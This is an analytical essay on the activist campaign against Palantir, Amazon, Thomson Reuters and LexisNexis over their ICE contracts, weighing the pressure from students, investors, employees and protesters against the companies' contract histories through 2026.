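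Students had more influence over how welcome the companies were on campus. Nathanson, a member of the National Lawyers Guild at Harvard, wrote that law schools gave the companies access to student mailing lists and rooms for training sessions. She reported that LexisNexis gave its campus representatives talking points that played down the ICE contracts, and that one representative asked the Guild to call off its students. She supported the protest, but if she was right, the company was at least paying attention. The College Fix reported that the petition had 1,894 signatures by autumn 2021.

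Ordinary consumers could boycott Amazon but not Palantir. Mijente had first asked Amazon to remove Palantir from its servers, as Amazon's workers had done in June 2018. On the day the 2018 report came out, Mijente began a broader petition against all of Amazon's contracts with DHS. Mijente's *Tell Amazon* (2018) pointed out that the company depended on consumers, "including millions of Latinx people", and had to protect its brand. It cited Amazon's recent decision to raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour, which it attributed to a public campaign.

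That petition had about 5,000 signatures after a month. On 15 July 2019, during Amazon's Prime Day sale, a coalition delivered over 200,000 by Mijente's count, or over 270,000 according to Democracy Now!'s *Workers and Activists Protest Amazon, Calling for an End to Labor Abuses* (2019). Many of the signatures came through other organisations, and the protesters also objected to Amazon's treatment of its workers, so the total is a poor measure of support for the demand about Palantir. Amazon said the government should decide what technology companies could sell to it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech*.

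### Investors

González already hoped in August 2019 that investors would "take note" of the protests, since Palantir was talking about selling shares to the public. Most of the pressure on investors came in September 2020, in the weeks before the shares began trading on the 30th. On 17 September dozens of activists rallied outside the New York offices of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and demanded that it sell its stake in Palantir. Mijente then organised a week of protests in Palo Alto, Denver and New York. On 28 September hundreds of people posted #DefundPalantir on Twitter.

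#NoTechForICE's *Palantir's Now Public, But Our Work Is Far From Finished* lists these protests alongside warnings from groups with different concerns. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members managed more than $4 trillion, objected to unequal voting rights that left the founders in control. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights and Amnesty International warned about human rights, and Amnesty asked Palantir to stop working for ICE until it could show it was not contributing to abuses.

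Investors had little power over Palantir. It listed existing shares and raised no new money, so people who refused to buy could lower the share price but could not cut off its funding. The founders' voting rights also protected them from a shareholder revolt. Karp told investors who wanted to change the company's customers or culture to "pick a different company". González recognised the problem but thought a public company still gave activists "more tools". Palantir warned investors in its filing that criticism of its customers could create dissatisfaction among customers, investors and employees. The warning shows that its lawyers took the possibility seriously, but companies list many such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

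Thomson Reuters shareholders voted on proposals from BCGEU, a Canadian public sector union that owned shares in the company. There is no sign that Mijente drafted them. The union asked the company to assess and report on the human rights risks of its work for ICE, which would not by itself have ended the contracts. In June 2020, 30% of independent shareholders supported this, according to BCGEU's *30% of Independent Shareholders call on Thomson Reuters to Examine Risks* (2020). A year later more than 70% did, but that came to only 19% of all votes. The Thomson family's holding company, which controlled about 68% of the shares, voted against the proposal, according to The Hill's *Majority of independent shareholders vote to review Thomson Reuters’ ICE contracts*.

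Investors seem much more willing to support a study than a ban. In May 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on its sales of facial recognition to governments, a separate issue from its hosting of Palantir. A proposal to stop the sales got 2.4% of the vote, and one to study their effects got 27.5%, according to Dastin (2019) in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*.

In 2026 Thomson Reuters' shareholders rejected BCGEU's proposal for an independent assessment of how police and immigration agencies use the company's products. BCGEU argued in *The Risk Multiplier* (2026) that lawsuits, bad publicity and unhappy staff threatened the value of the shares. The proposal got about 3% of all votes on 10 June. If the family's share of the vote was about the same as in 2021, roughly one independent vote in ten was in favour. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance consultant, told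 Kerber that the largest investors either thought the measure unnecessary or did not want a confrontation with the Trump administration. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it voted against the proposal because the company did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. Thomson Reuters had adopted the United Nations' principles on business and human rights in 2022, after pressure from BCGEU, and the union's earlier success may have made it harder to win support for the later proposal.

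## Did the pressure change what the companies did?

None of the campaign's main targets (Palantir, Amazon, Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns LexisNexis) has stopped working for ICE, and Palantir and the two data brokers have won larger contracts since. The protests did damage Palantir's reputation and may have made it harder for the company to hire graduates for a year or two.

### Palantir's contracts

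In early August 2019, Mijente published a report on Palantir that drew attention to the upcoming renewal of its ICM contract with ICE, according to Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* (2019). The renewal was therefore a fair test of the campaign. On 19 August, three days after protesters blocked the company's cafeteria, contract documents appeared online showing that ICE had extended the deal for up to three years without competitive bidding, according to Washington Technology's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019).

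ICE renewed its software contract with Palantir for about $49.9 million, according to Government Technology's *ICE Renews Controversial Palantir Software Contract*. That is over $16 million a year, compared with about $10 million a year between 2014 and 2019. ICE had blacked out the price, but Mother Jones' *ICE Accidentally Just Revealed How Much its New Contract With Peter Thiel’s* explained that anyone could read it by copying the text into a word processor. A federal contract record, HigherGov's *GS35F0086U-70CTD019FR0000268*, shows the order running until March 2023, six months longer than the original three years.

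Larger awards followed:

| Awarded | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Building and running ICM | $53.1 million |
| 2019 | ICM, up to three years | $49.9 million |
| 2022 | ICM, five years | $95.5 million |
| 2025 | ImmigrationOS | $30 million in April, about $60 million after renewal in September |

The 2022 figure comes from FedScoop. The ImmigrationOS figures come from a Washington Post investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*. ICE wanted ImmigrationOS to help it choose whom to arrest, make deportations quicker and cheaper, and track people who leave the country voluntarily.

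During Trump's first presidency, Palantir said it would not work directly with ERO, the deportation division, because of the risk to human rights. Its critics cared about this limit, and the company observed it for a few years. The campaign probably didn't cause the limit, since Palantir's contracts were with HSI before the campaign existed. But it may have helped push the company to state the limit publicly, in December 2019 and in a 2020 letter to Amnesty International. In spring 2025 Palantir told its staff that it would support ERO. Executives cited a shift in public opinion on immigration and Trump's order that HSI give priority to immigration enforcement.

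The ICM contract was small for Palantir. The company's total revenue in 2019 was $743 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020), and the renewal brought in about 2% of that amount per year. Under the campaign's theory, a company should give up such a contract fairly easily once it becomes a nuisance.

Palantir explained in its 2020 share-listing documents why protests might not change what it did. It warned investors that "being perceived as yielding to activism" could harm its relations with customers, including government agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020). It therefore had to weigh the protests against all of its government business, and any withdrawal would have looked more like giving in as the protests became more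 public.

### The data brokers

Thomson Reuters has let some immigration contracts lapse. According to LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE, Part 2* (2026), a contract to alert ICE when jails booked people in ended around 2023, and one that gave CBP access to CLEAR ended in August 2024. There is no sign that protest caused either to end, and LexisNexis in effect took over the jail alerts.

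A third contract, worth $22.8 million, gave ICE number-plate data and was due to end on 31 May 2026. In March about 200 Thomson Reuters employees asked the company not to renew it. Many worked in St Paul, Minnesota, next to Minneapolis, where federal agents had shot two people dead in January. Kerber reported in June that the contract had been listed as due to end in May, but it is unclear whether anything replaced it. DHS had meanwhile placed a new order for CLEAR, worth up to $7.4 million over three years, according to HigherGov's *GS02F026DA 70RTAC26FR0000018*.

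Thomson Reuters soon made up any loss. In September 2026 ICE gave one of its subsidiaries a five-year agreement worth $125 million (Smith, 2026, *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA*). The agreement is for a service meant to monitor a million people and detect possible crime and fraud before they happen. In 2019 the organisers valued all of Thomson Reuters' ICE contracts at no more than $54.4 million.

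ICE had planned in July to award this agreement without competition, but withdrew the plan in August. Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters* linked the withdrawal to public outcry, including another letter from about 200 of the company's employees. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that ICE cited "industry feedback". Nobody has published that feedback, but rival companies had an obvious interest in being able to bid. In the end, ICE received one offer, from Thomson Reuters.

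LexisNexis's business with immigration agencies grew even faster. In 2019 the organisers valued RELX's ICE contracts at $2.2 million, and LexisNexis later won one worth $22.1 million. In February 2023 more than 80 organisations asked DHS to cancel that contract, but DHS renewed it. Mijente and two other groups had also sued LexisNexis in Cook County, Illinois, in August 2022, alleging that the company sold immigrants' data without consent and helped ICE arrest people as they left jail. A judge dismissed the case in April 2024, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing under the state's consumer law, and they did not appeal.

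*ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that in August 2026 ICE was planning to pay LexisNexis millions more for data that it could feed into a Palantir system, partly for ERO's use. The organisers had warned about this kind of link in 2019.

Thomson Reuters mostly improved its procedures, and shareholders had more to do with these changes than Mijente did. After it adopted the UN principles on human rights, the company set up a steering committee and commissioned human rights assessments. It also says customers may not use CLEAR to find undocumented people for deportation solely because of their immigration status, but it would not tell LawNext whether it places specific limits on ICE.

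In April 2019, Berkeley's council passed an ordinance to stop the city from doing business with ICE's data brokers, which was roughly what the groups had asked for in 2018.

### Sponsorships and dissent among employees

Three events dropped Palantir as a sponsor in 2019, according to Kesslen and Ingram. A digital privacy conference in Berkeley, which Palantir had sponsored since 2011, dropped it in June. Lesbians Who Tech followed in September and the Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest conference for women in technology, in October. Losing Grace Hopper probably mattered most, because companies recruit there.

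Pressure clearly caused at least one such decision. A blogger at the privacy site PogoWasRight, who had signed a protest letter about Palantir's work for ICE, recalled that the event stopped accepting the company's sponsorship as a result. It is harder to credit Mijente in particular, because the Berkeley conference cited family separation, and the general outcry may have mattered more than Mijente's research.

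In 2018, more than 200 Palantir employees signed a letter to Karp about the company's work for ICE. *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019) revealed the letter in August 2019. Palantir had about 2,400 employees in 2020, so the signatories may have been around one in twelve. In August 2019, more than 60 employees signed a milder petition asking the company to give its profits from ICE to charity, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Palantir workers are split over the company's work with ICE*. Karp kept the contracts and said the company was committed to working with the US government.

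The letter may have been a response to Mijente's first protest at Palantir, in July 2018. But the employees were also reading the news about separated families, and workers at other companies had written similar letters without Mijente's prompting.

Dissent returned when Palantir began working with ERO. Several employees resigned, including Brianna Katherine Martin, a government strategist who left in May 2025. That month thirteen former employees published a letter accusing technology companies, including Palantir, of helping to normalise authoritarianism. Thirteen is a small number for a company with about 4,000 staff, but NPR reported that Palantir asks most departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that many still own its shares.

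Billie Little, a lawyer and editor who organised the March 2026 letter at Thomson Reuters, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired her for it. She also told NPR that managers had turned off comments on an internal post about the subject (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Did Palantir find it harder to hire?

Rodriguez claimed in 2025 that the campaign had made it difficult for Palantir to recruit graduates, "at least for a time". She gave no figures. The best test would be how many graduates turned down Palantir's job offers each year, but no such numbers seem to be public.

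Any trouble Palantir had recruiting did not last. The company grew from about 2,400 employees in September 2020, according to Fortune (2020), to about 4,000 in 2025, and its revenue nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. This growth does not contradict Rodriguez, because a company can recruit poorly for a year or two and still grow over five years.

Some evidence supports her. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2020 that activists had pushed Palantir's recruiters off college campuses. But Charles Moore, who recruited executives and engineers for the whole industry, estimated that fewer than 10% of candidates ask about an employer's social positions. The proportion could easily have been higher among the computer science students Mijente was aiming at on a few politically active campuses.

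*Palantir's CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers* (Gordon, 2023) reports that by January 2023 Karp was openly telling people who disliked the company's government work not to join. He would have been less likely to do so if Palantir had been badly short of applicants. The campaign probably deterred some graduates from joining Palantir in 2019 and 2020, but nobody has shown that it deterred enough to delay any work for ICE.

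### Did protest drive Palantir out of the Bay Area?

Rodriguez said Mijente believes its work was "part of what pushed" Palantir to move its headquarters. The timing is consistent with that claim. Protesters outside the company's cafeteria in August 2019 chanted "Get out of our town!", according to CBS News' *Anti-ICE Protesters Block Access to Palo Alto Software Company* (2019). A year later, Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020) listed a Denver address.

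Karp used his letter in that document to complain about Silicon Valley. He wrote that the company shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments" and that Silicon Valley's engineers knew no more than anyone else about what justice requires. He didn't mention the ICE protests. His complaints are consistent with the company being tired of hostile neighbours, but also with it wanting to look reliable to the Pentagon. Mijente's claim is modest enough to be plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

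Even if the pressure contributed to Palantir's move from Palo Alto, it would be a limited victory, because the company kept its ICE contracts and an office in the city.

In 2026 Palantir announced that it was moving again, to Miami, citing lower taxes and a friendlier business climate. Reta wrote in *Protests follow Palantir into South Florida* that protests and legislative challenges in Colorado had also prompted the move, but she quoted no one from the company saying so. Dozens of people demonstrated near the company's temporary office. Cathy Carrillo of Mijente called this the start of "Palantir's Unwelcoming Party".

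### Should companies make this decision?

Karp argued in the Washington Post in September 2019 that elected representatives and judges, not "unelected engineers running global businesses", should make public policy. Michael Posner of New York University's business school replied in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct* that companies choose their customers and have a duty to address the harm that results.

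Posner has the better argument when only one company is involved. A supplier that turns down a contract does not overrule anyone, because the government can hire another. Palantir itself turned down work for ERO for years on human rights grounds, and Karp has boasted of walking away from contracts he thought unethical.

Karp's objection is stronger against the campaign's larger aim. Mijente hoped that enough refusals would halt a government policy. Someone who thinks deportation policy is legitimate can reasonably object to private companies having that power. Mijente's supporters would answer that the policy violates rights that no election can take away, so the disagreement is about deportation itself rather than who should decide.

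### Could ICE manage without them?

Another common objection is that ICE would replace any company that left. This has happened with the data brokers. LexisNexis took over the jail alerts from Thomson Reuters, and Thomson Reuters is now taking over monitoring work that CACI, a defence contractor, did from 2020 to 2025. ICE also moved to replace Palantir's FALCON with a system of its own.

ICM was different. In May 2019 ICE asked whether any other company could support Palantir's software, while stating that it assumed a switch was "not feasible at this time", according to Washington Technology. Officials who want to keep a supplier have a reason to exaggerate how hard replacing it would be. Even so, HSI would probably have faced months of disruption if Palantir had left that September. The campaign had picked a supplier that ICE badly needed, but Palantir had little reason to leave.

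Activists have also questioned whether technology companies are the right target. In February 2026, Gary Levi of the Tech Workers Coalition ranked ICE's contractors by how much they were paid in 2025. CSI Aviation, which runs deportation flights, and the private prison company GEO Group were at the top. Palantir was twelfth in his table, with $660 million, although he called it thirteenth in the text.

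The amounts in Levi's *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE* look too high for a single year. Palantir's known ICE contracts from 2022 and 2025 total about $155 million, spread over several years. Levi may have counted the full value of multiyear contracts. The ranking of companies is still roughly believable, since aircraft and prisons cost more than software. But it does not show that technology is unimportant to ICE. Several of the companies ranked above Palantir, including Inserso and Steampunk, provide IT services, and a database can affect more arrests than a jail that costs more.

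ICE arrested more than 51,000 people in July 2026, according to Cox. There is no evidence that the campaign has ever reduced arrests. A small effect would be almost impossible to detect, because arrests depend far more on presidential policy and funding from Congress.

### The protests of 2025 and 2026

By August 2025 Mijente had joined Purge Palantir, a coalition that also opposes Palantir's work for the Israeli military. Truthout's *Organizers Are Demanding Palantir Drop Contracts With ICE and Israeli Military* describes protests at the company's offices in five cities on 14 July. About 200 people blocked traffic in Palo Alto, and police arrested four people in New York. Some of the groups had disrupted a recruiting event in San Francisco the month before. Activists in Seattle began pressing Washington State's investment board, which manages public pensions, to sell its $73.4 million stake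 in Palantir.

Workers began writing letters again after the Minneapolis killings. More than 450 employees of companies including Google, Amazon and OpenAI had signed a letter at ICEout.tech by 27 January 2026, according to LeadDev's *Meet the tech workers taking a stand against ICE* (2026). Levi counted over a thousand signatures on a separate letter at Google and over a thousand at Salesforce, where about 700 workers had signed a letter in 2018.

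Most of this repeats the methods of 2018 to 2020: letters from workers, protests at offices, interference with recruiting and appeals to investors. The ICEout.tech letter added a political request, asking chief executives to call the White House as well as cancel contracts. Technology leaders had called the White House in October 2025, and Trump dropped his threat to send the National Guard to San Francisco.

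Purge Palantir publishes a list of members of Congress who take money from the company. Its activists told Constanze Kurz and Timur Vorkul that 12 or 14 members up for re-election had promised to take no more. The activists saw little chance of reducing Palantir's federal revenue under Trump and thought campaigners in Europe might have more leverage. Some of Mijente's allies thus now find politicians easier to move than Palantir, the reverse of Mijente's reasoning in 2018.

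Levi, who wants the new protests to succeed, wrote that the campaigns during Trump's first term had "no effect on corporate policy". He blamed fading public outrage after Joe Biden took office, and executives who told staff that their "hands are tied" because they could lose all their government business if they dropped ICE. He suggested that workers instead press their employers to stop serving Palantir, as Mijente first asked Amazon to do in 2018.

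His verdict is slightly too harsh, because a few technology companies outside Mijente's main targets have given in to pressure. In September 2019 Barry Crist, chief executive of the software company Chef, announced that it would not renew its contracts with ICE and CBP, days after a former employee withdrew code that Chef's customers relied on. In January 2026 the airline Avelo also stopped flying for ICE, which Levi called a significant victory. The next month the French company Capgemini said it would sell its American subsidiary that worked for ICE, after criticism in France. Chef depended on programmers who shared their code for free, Avelo on ordinary passengers and Capgemini on its reputation in France, whereas Palantir depends on none of these.
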